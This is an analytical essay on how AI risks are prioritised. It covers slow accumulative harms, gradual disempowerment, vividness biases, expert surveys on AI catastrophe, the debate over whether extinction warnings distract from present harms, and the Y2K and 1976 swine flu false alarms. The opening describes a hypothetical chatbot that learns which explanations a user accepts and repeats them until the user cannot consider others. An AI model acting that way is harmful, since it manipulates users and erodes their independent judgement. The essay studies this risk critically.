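Safety teams may overlook slow harms because of how they test AI systems. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many conversations, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps repeating them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others. A reviewer who reads the answers one at a time might approve them all.

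Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis is that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons:

- **Salience:** an engineered epidemic is easy to picture and describe, and a reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer. A slow loss of confidence or independence may leave nothing so clear to examine. (Psychologists have tested the effects of vividness in experiments.)
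- **Attribution:** if someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, the person may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both.
- **Measurement:** a test of single answers can have a clear target and a repeatable score. For a gradual change, researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

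In their position paper, Li and colleagues say they do not rank gradual harms above existential threats or assume that the two are equally severe. They argue that a less visible harm may be just as significant, which is true, but low visibility isn't evidence that a harm is large. They also don't measure how much attention safety teams give to each kind of risk.

The studies it cites are modest. Social media users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed it more often. In a three-week study, flattering chatbots affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. A four-week chatbot trial found no significant effects from the types of use researchers assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the heavier use may not have caused them. All of this evidence concerns individuals over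 short periods, so we can infer very little from it about whether institutions will fail.

Li and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the product, in response to the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. A chatbot sold as a long-term personal adviser would need much more study than a tool for one isolated task. They also warn that monitoring for harmful patterns could itself damage privacy, because it can require sensitive conversation histories.

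### Do the harms compound or only add?

Suppose a cyberattack would cost a country $10 billion and a wave of disinformation would cost $5 billion. If the disinformation delays repairs and raises the cost of the attack to $20 billion, the total is $25 billion instead of $15 billion. The harms have compounded, as Bales's second claim requires, but the country can still pay and recover. It would collapse permanently only if damage kept accumulating faster than the country could repair it.

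Suppose damage is measured on an invented scale that runs from 0, for a healthy society, to 100, for one that can repair nothing. If AI adds 6 points a year and institutions always repair 20% of the existing damage each year, damage levels off at 30. But damage may slow repairs. If the repair rate falls steadily from 20% at 0 to 10% at 50 and zero at 100, institutions can never repair more than 5 points a year, so the same 6 points a year bring the society to 100 in about 50 years.

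With smaller amounts of new damage, a society in which damage slows repair can still reach a stable level, but it becomes much easier to push over the edge:

| New damage per year | Level where damage settles | Sudden shock that would cause collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11 | more than 77 points |
| 4 points | 28 | more than 45 points |
| 4.8 points | 40 | more than 20 points |
| above 5 points | never settles | none needed |

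The third column corresponds to Kasirzadeh's triggering event. As everyday harm rises from 2 to 4.8 points a year, the shock that would cause collapse shrinks by about three-quarters. Real societies may not work like this. The accumulative hypothesis depends on whether damage slows repair, and by how much.

Researchers have good evidence of cascades in some systems. Kasirzadeh cites power grids, where one failed station can overload others, and automated trading, where a small error can set off a chain of responses. It is much less certain whether lost trust or lost jobs spread in a similar way. Bales cites historical and economic work that links inequality to political instability, but also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

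Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Connections can also help recovery, because undamaged regions can send food, equipment and expertise to damaged ones.

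### Do institutions correct them?

Harms sometimes provoke a response that reduces other harms. Bales's example is a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation. He leaves such interactions out because he expects harmful interactions to dominate in the worst scenarios. That assumption is reasonable for those scenarios but not for a typical future.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the accumulative hypothesis to jobs and inequality. It compares the polarisation AI could cause with the industrial revolution and says that cascading effects leading to catastrophic transitions are likely. Industrialisation brought long periods of hardship and unrest. But many industrial countries later adopted factory laws, extended the vote and set up social insurance, so the comparison is also evidence that institutions can recover.

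Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a reason to doubt that this would happen again. Workers could press for reforms partly because their strikes stopped the factories. If AI ran the factories, a strike would achieve little. The history of industrialisation is therefore less reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about most other economic shocks.

Critics reply that people could protect themselves in other ways, such as by owning shares in AI companies or by having governments tax those companies and distribute the money. This could keep people rich for a long time, but they would depend on property and tax laws that a government might change once it no longer needed their work. Critics also suggest that people could ask trustworthy AI systems for advice and change course if the systems predicted disempowerment. A warning would help, but a government that benefited from the situation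 might refuse to reform.

One commenter on *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* objects more simply that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives. Arms-control treaties and limits on pollution are examples. It is unclear whether people would do so early enough, and in enough countries, when those who held back might lose to competitors.

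Another reader, in a comment on *gradual disempowerment*, asked for more concrete scenarios and firmer empirical claims. The follow-up post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* complains that even very capable readers accept that AI could make human labour less important, then avoid the implications for the state and culture and return to details of the economic model. That may describe their reactions accurately, but it isn't evidence for the later steps, which the argument needs most.

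### What would count against the hypothesis?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to track or predict. She replies that its complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work. She proposes that regulators monitor different sectors, share their data and look for early warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But a more realistic account may not be easier to test, and she leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work. She also calls for computer simulations and checks against historical data.

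In the early years, counting harms would be a poor test of whether a society is heading for collapse. On the invented scale, with 6 new points of damage a year, total damage after five years is about 20 in the society that will stabilise, where the repair rate stays constant, and 21 in the one that will collapse, where damage slows repairs. A real survey could never detect that difference. The repair rates, 20% and about 16%, would already be easier to tell apart.

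Researchers could therefore test the accumulative hypothesis by tracking recovery times: how long hospitals take to restore services after cyberattacks of similar size, how quickly people abandon a false rumour after a correction, and how soon workers who lose their jobs to automation find others at similar pay. If AI caused more harm for years while these times stayed the same or got shorter, that would be substantial evidence against the hypothesis. If several lengthened together, that would support it, though a recession or a war could also lengthen them.

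The most useful evidence about gradual disempowerment would come from attempts to take decisions back from automated systems. If courts, companies and public agencies regularly reversed automation that had gone wrong, even when this was expensive and their competitors did not follow, the loss of influence would not look permanent. Countries that live largely on oil revenue offer a rough test of whether governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Many are autocracies. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work, so it offers only limited evidence that governments would keep serving people they didn't need.

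A year without a collapse is weak evidence either way, because the accumulative hypothesis allows damage to build up for a long time before one. Kasirzadeh's diagram has no units on its time axis and includes temporary recoveries. Unless researchers decide in advance how much the hypothesis requires recovery to slow, and by when, believers can fit any year to it, even a good one, by calling the improvement temporary.

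## Do vivid scenarios distort judgement or draw attention from present harms?

A blackout across three continents is much easier to picture than a slow decline in how quickly institutions recover. If people judge a risk by how easily they can picture it, dramatic scenarios will get too much weight wherever a threat model relies on human judgement. Some critics also argue that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI already causes. Psychologists have studied vividness since the 1970s, but only a few recent studies have directly tested the critics' claim.

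### Judged causes of death

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for its effects on beliefs about how often different causes kill people in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They expected people to overestimate sensational causes such as homicide and underestimate "quiet killers" such as diabetes.

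In the study, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group chosen because its members were well informed, compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. The students also tended to think that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

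In another experiment, the researchers told 40 students that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The estimates below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme answers.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
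| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students' main error was that they generally guessed too high for causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and too low for more common ones. How dramatic a cause was also seemed to affect their estimates. Their estimate for homicide was less than half the real number, but about twice what their general pattern of errors would predict for a cause that common. Their estimate for diabetes was about a third of what the pattern would predict.

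News coverage may have been one reason for the biases. In one year, a local newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide killed more people. Explaining the biases and asking participants to avoid them did not help.

Many textbooks cite this research as proof that the news distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, noticed that Lichtenstein and colleagues had never statistically tested the difference between dramatic and quiet causes. He tested it in their data and in two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that used nearly the same list of causes of death. In all three, the media gave dramatic causes more coverage than their share of deaths warranted, but only the American students of the 1970s overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones. Together, the three sets of estimates were about seven times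 as likely if drama made no difference as if it did. People's estimates followed the deaths they could recall among people they knew, not media coverage.

The later studies were small, with 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur compared rankings, which can miss errors in the size of people's estimates. His result still casts doubt on the textbook claim for familiar causes of death, but it may not carry over to AI catastrophes. People who read too much about homicide can partly correct their estimates by remembering how friends and relatives died. They can't do this for an AI takeover, which has never happened, so they can rely only on arguments and stories.

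### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Tversky and Kahneman also found that adding details to a scenario can make people think it more likely. In 1982, they asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Other forecasters there estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and their average was 0.47%.

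A break in relations after an invasion is only one kind of break, so it can't be more likely than a break for any reason. But the invasion gave forecasters a cause, which made the story more convincing. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific event to be more likely than the general one that includes it. In the best-known example, most people who read about Linda, a politically active woman, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

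Whether people commit the conjunction fallacy depends on the profile and the wording of the question. When psychologists ran a similar experiment with several profiles, the one about a man named James did not produce the fallacy. People also tend to make fewer mistakes when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

Every threat modeler faces this problem, because a useful scenario has many steps, and each step can make the story more convincing while making the whole sequence less likely. A reader who found every step of the earlier ten-step attack plausible would probably guess much higher than its 11% chance. Besides assigning a probability to each step, an analyst can estimate the probability of the broader event separately and check that no scenario within it is rated more likely than the event itself.

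Such a check shows that two estimates conflict, but not which one is wrong. The forecasters who gave 0.14% may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, in which case the detailed scenario corrected an oversight. Detailed AI scenarios can likewise draw attention to a route that a vague question about "AI disasters" would not bring to mind. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

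### Dread and the neglect of large numbers

Paul Slovic, one of Lichtenstein's co-authors, also studied what people mean when they call something risky. He and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts put it 20th. Yet both the students and the League members thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list.

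Slovic found that several features of a hazard tend to go together, including lack of control, the potential to kill many people at once and a feeling of dread. People saw hazards that scored high on this combination as riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. Pachur suggests that what Lichtenstein and colleagues called drama overlaps with dread.

Dread of a rare disaster can be reasonable. Someone who expects almost no deaths from nuclear power in a normal year, but fears a meltdown, has noticed the difference between a typical year and the tail of the distribution. Expected loss includes both, so this fear can correct an estimate based only on ordinary years. It becomes a bias when it stays the same however unlikely the disaster is.

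People can also give a catastrophe too little weight because they respond weakly to large numbers. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and other economists asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil-filled ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people imagined a single bird covered in oil, however many birds were at risk. A planner who reacted to human deaths in the same way would see little difference between a disaster that killed 100,000 people and Scenario B, which kills 10 million. The students who estimated heart disease deaths at 25,900 instead of 738,000 made a related error by underestimating a large total.

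A frightening image can therefore draw people's attention to a catastrophe without making them give enough weight to its size. Warnings of extinction from AI may not even attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Drawing on earlier psychological research, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives.

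They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after prominent scientists warned of extinction in 2023, but rose in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Such a death is vivid but affects one family at a time, so vividness can also draw attention to mundane harms. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy groups, recommend using such stories regardless of how common the harm is, because people will judge it by how easily they remember an example. That may work for a campaign, but a planner comparing harms has to correct for the effect of these stories, as with stories about extinction.

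### What 272 experts expected

Experts can make the same errors, and for most AI risks they have little data to correct them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The researchers recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

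For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. For example, an expert might put 60 points on the two lowest levels, 30 on the next two and 10 on catastrophic. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' points on the catastrophic level to get the probability of catastrophe.

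Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level by 2030 if no new safeguards were introduced. The table shows four of the risks they considered most severe.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
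|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave high probabilities to slower harms as well as sudden disasters. Even with pragmatic safeguards, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic, and inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. They still gave each of the 24 risks a chance above 5%.

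The threshold explains part of this. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe without expecting mass deaths. Serious and organised crime costs the UK at least £37 billion a year, so its combined losses would pass $100 billion within three years. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot test showed that some AI risks already cost more than that every year. So a 10% chance of "catastrophe" could partly mean a 10% chance that mundane losses reach a very large total.

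The results also do not mean that a catastrophe is almost certain, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but these risks overlap and probably share causes.

The experts may also have overestimated the danger. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and each expert rated the risks in their own field, where they may worry most. Saeri and colleagues add that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, which is the same vividness problem that psychologists found in ordinary people. But their comparison of specialists with the whole group shows no simple preference for dramatic risks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth of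 the 24 risks, although specialists had ranked it 20th for severity.

### Why superforecasters gave much lower figures

In 2022, AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance of various global disasters and tried to change each other's minds. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts.

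These figures are far below 21.5%, but the tournament required about 800 million deaths instead of 1 million and had no financial threshold. Suppose that a 21.5% chance of at least 1 million deaths is right and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event five times rarer. The chance of at least 800 million deaths is then about 0.2%. If each tenfold increase makes it ten times rarer, the chance is about 0.03%. Both results fall within the tournament's range, so the different definitions alone could explain the gap.

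Question wording can't explain the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts in the tournament, because both groups answered the same question and the experts' median was 35 times higher. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have spent so much time with disaster scenarios that the scenarios came to seem likely. Superforecasters have better records, but mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two. All these forecasts predate ChatGPT. The choice of group matters a great deal to planners, because for an event that kills 800 million people, the superforecasters' probability of 0.01% gives 80,000 expected deaths by 2030, while the experts' 0.35% gives 2.8 million.

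### The claim that extinction distracts

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. Price criticises their editorial, among others, arguing that disastrous possibilities deserve attention even when they are unlikely. A House of Lords committee took a similar view to *Nature*'s, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as disinformation and child sexual exploitation material, though it did not rule out catastrophes.

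*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects critics' objections to warnings about existential risk. *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race to build powerful AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. They also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use the subject to look responsible while their products do harm, and that politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, distrusts the warnings because some of the people giving them have invested heavily in AI companies.

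These reasons could hold even if people can worry about more than one thing at a time. A company could use talk of extinction to gain influence over new laws even if the public remained just as worried about biased hiring software. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, was mainly concerned with institutions when she said in October 2023 that such talk redirects resources and lawmakers' attention.

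Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more investment and more power for executives, and the second is that these effects take attention from present harms. They find little evidence that the talk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the concern about existential risk. More investment could also fund work on present harms. Executives did sign the best-known statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with no obvious financial interest.

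Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so he has a stake in the debate. The objections are still good. They show that the critics have not proved their case, but not whether the distraction is real.

### Does reading about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

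People who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. There was no consistent fall in their concern about present harms:

| Rating of present harms after reading about extinction | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | up 0.18 | up 0.12, not significant after correction |
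| Likelihood (1–10) | up 0.36, not significant after correction | no clear change |
| Impact (1–10) | down 0.42, borderline | no clear change |

The correction accounts for the fact that researchers who test many hypotheses will find some effects by chance. The fall in the impact rating is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to.

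They also rated the impact of existential and present harms similarly. Extinction would be much worse than biased software, so this may be another case of people neglecting scale. The questionnaire may also have limited their answers, because someone who gives bias a 9 out of 10 has almost no room to rate extinction higher.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a few alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. They don't show what happens after years of such headlines. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, so the experiments don't show what people do when they have to choose between them, as a newspaper editor does when filling a front page.

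The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the common claim of distraction isn't true. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

### Budgets, laws and research agendas

Officials could move money and staff from one kind of harm to the other without any change in public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between public concern and the allocation of resources in a review of the evidence. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance plans can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulation are still unknown.

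In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and in May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The months that followed provide a rough test of whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. If they did, the laws passed and grants awarded in that period should show signs of it.

US policy showed few signs of the distraction that critics described. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks, and Buolamwini called it comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one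 covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with present harms. That is a reasonable argument only if those governments and processes did deal with them.

Grants to organisations that work on present harms also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

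Search data are mixed on whether existential risk draws attention from present harms. From January 2022 onwards, when Google searches about existential risk were more common than usual, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to be more common and searches about AI and copyright less common, even after adjusting for general interest in AI. Both associations were modest, and most other topics and campaigners showed no clear relationship. Other events could have affected both kinds of search, so these patterns can't show that one caused the other.

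This evidence counts against a large, immediate diversion of resources. It is weaker evidence against a slower one, because the figures end in 2023 and foundations often take more than a year to change their priorities. It also can't rule out that grants for work on present harms would have grown faster without the extinction warnings, since interest in AI grew enormously that year.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the amount of attention present harms receive or their share of it. Suppose a government has 50 officials working on AI, all on present harms. After warnings about extinction, it hires 50 more and assigns 40 of them to catastrophic risks. Now 60 officials work on present harms instead of 50, but they make up 60% of the total instead of 100%. People who expected the government to hire 50 more officials anyway will say that the warnings diverted 40 of them from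 present harms, while people who think the warnings led to the hiring will say that work on present harms gained 10.

Environmental policy raises the same difficulty. Burning fossil fuels causes climate change and much of the air pollution that contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Climate campaigners could have concentrated on the pollution, which harms people now, but measures to cut greenhouse gases often clean the air too, and many rich countries reduced air pollution before they paid much attention to the climate. Some AI policies may also address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Requiring developers to report serious incidents, for example, could reveal both biased decisions and early signs of a dangerous model. But a laboratory test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would do nothing for someone whom biased software had rejected for a job.

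The best evidence that dramatic scenarios divert resources from present harms would come from an institution that had to choose between them on a fixed budget. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion looks like an example, but the company said that other policies would cover the problem. It has not published staffing and spending figures from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the work shrank or only moved. Research agendas are even harder to check. When a university hires a specialist in AI takeover, no public record shows whether it would otherwise have hired someone who studies biased hiring software.

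## What happened to priorities when predicted catastrophes did not arrive?

When a warning has a date, outsiders can check what happened to plans and budgets after that date. If the catastrophe did not come, the people who had prepared for it usually disagree about why. Their explanations fall into four groups, and each supports a different change in priorities.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Reasonable response |
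|---|---|---|
| The prediction was wrong | Places that took no precautions were fine too | Correct the threat model and spend less |
| It was early | The steps leading to the catastrophe continue, but more slowly | Move the date and keep preparing |
| The event was averted | Places that took no precautions suffered | Keep the precautions |
| It was always a small chance | Forecasters gave a low probability beforehand | Change little |

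One warning can contain several predictions, so more than one explanation may be right.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so in 2000 many computers might read the year as 1900. By the late 1990s, predictions of the result ranged from billing errors to the collapse of modern society. According to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, two US senators who led a special committee on the problem predicted in March 1999 that Americans would notice "a bump in the road" but would not face a long breakdown of essential services, and that the worst effects would be abroad.

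They gave no probability. The clearest numerical forecast came in late 1998 and early 1999, when analysts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside machines such as lifts and medical equipment) would fail.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes hundreds of faults from the date change, including late Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards and a degraded spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. Americans had spent about $100 billion on preparations, and the committee judged the effort justified.

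In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63% called the Y2K problem mostly hype, and Newsday describes how people came to see it as a joke or even a hoax. Defenders of the repairs attribute this view to the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a danger look smaller than it was. A repaired payroll system pays everyone on time, just as one that never had a fault would, so people see little evidence that the repair was needed.

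But officials can also use this argument to defend a useless programme, because they can credit their precautions whenever the predicted catastrophe does not arrive. To find out whether the precautions mattered, investigators need to look at places that faced the same danger and did less about it.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) looks at places that prepared little for the Y2K bug. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had serious failures. Many small American firms also prepared little and had few problems.

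Quiggin adds that the evidence was available in time to act on it. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to raise the alarm, expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999. He concludes that governments and companies wasted most of the money, and that they should have waited for faults to appear in most systems before fixing them.

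Defenders had answers to the international comparison. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Senate committee added that countries which started late could copy other countries' repairs, and that many organisations set their clocks back. Some trouble also went unreported. On an international website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there.

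Quiggin replies that Italy had computers everywhere, and that countries with older equipment should have had more failures if the standard account was right. Italy is good evidence that checking every system was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that no checks were needed, because Italians did repair some of the systems whose failure would have been most serious. Neither side was neutral, since the committee had spent two years urging people to prepare and Quiggin had written in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

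The forecast about chips was wrong. By the last quarter of 1999, analysts had used test results to cut the expected failure rate from 2–3% to 0.001%, a drop that repairs cannot explain. Engineers did find and correct real faults in financial software, so they probably averted some failures, though perhaps at a much higher cost than necessary.

Attention then moved on from Y2K quickly. Governments had expected programmes to run for years but closed them within months. The Senate committee disbanded on schedule on 29 February 2000, a date people had worried about because some programs might not recognise 2000 as a leap year. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman declared the bug dead. Part of the concern passed to a related danger, as the committee wanted Congress to turn next to protecting infrastructure from hackers.

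Hardly anyone checked whether the money had been well spent. Australia, where estimated spending was A$12 billion, published a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin thinks incentives explain this. Before the date, a manager who argued for doing less would have gained little by being right and could have faced blame or a lawsuit after any failure. Afterwards, nobody who had supported the spending had much reason to ask whether it was too high.

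### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, an influenza virus similar to the one from the 1918 pandemic infected an estimated 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. When government advisers met in March, most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures and agreed only that a pandemic was possible. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then recommended producing enough vaccine for the entire population, and President Ford accepted the plan.

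In September, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published an estimate based on judgements from experts, including some of the advisers. They calculated the benefits of vaccination for an epidemic with a 10% probability. An epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without prevention, they estimated, which gives an expected loss of $600 million. The programme's budget was $137 million, so the programme would have been worth its budget if it prevented about 23% of the expected loss, ignoring side effects and any costs outside the budget.

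The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination began in October, and Sencer and Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that it reached 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it on 16 December after finding more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. Researchers later confirmed the link. In February 1977, a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

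The swine flu virus found at Fort Dix in 1976 had already failed to spread for about eight months before vaccinations began, so vaccination did not avert a pandemic. The prediction was not merely premature either, because the H1N1 virus that returned in 1977 closely resembled a strain from 1950 and had nothing to do with the Fort Dix outbreak.

Some experts were wrong about how regularly pandemics occur. On the day that CDC identified the virus, the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, citing outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Three dates are very little evidence for a cycle, and the next pandemic did not come until 2009 (apart from the milder 1977 outbreak). But the best explanation for the absence of a pandemic is that one was unlikely to begin with, as advisers who put the chance between 2% and 20% had thought.

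A small chance of an epidemic can justify making a vaccine without justifying its immediate use. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination, and air travellers could spread the disease across the country sooner. This was a serious objection, but it weakened with every month that laboratories worldwide found no further spread.

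Sencer and Millar, who both worked on the programme, still argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. The memo to the health secretary similarly said that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. That comparison leaves out the harm that unnecessary vaccination might do. Sencer and Millar do accept that the decision to start vaccinating based on one outbreak deserves serious debate.

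Federal agencies continued planning for influenza after the false alarm. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) describes how they wrote the country's first pandemic plan in 1978. To improve the country's readiness, CDC intended to buy 8–9 million doses of seasonal vaccine, but it bought 3.4 million for one winter and 2.4 million for the next. Budget constraints ended the scheme after 1980. In 1995, fewer than 60% of state health departments saw a need for their own pandemic plan.

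Large budgets returned only after the anthrax attacks of 2001 and after the H5N1 bird flu virus re-emerged in people in 2003. States eventually received $550 million to prepare for a pandemic. Many officials expected H5N1 to cause the next pandemic, but a different virus spread around the world in 2009. Iskander and colleagues think the response showed the value of the planning, much of which, such as better laboratory tests and vaccine production, was useful against either virus.

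### Terrorist attacks and Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials prepared for others that might be as bad or worse. By 2005, federal planners had written 15 national scenarios, of which 12 were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion and the release of plague. The other three were a pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. The planners wanted the scenarios to cover the range of tasks that responders might face, and did not assign a probability to each event.

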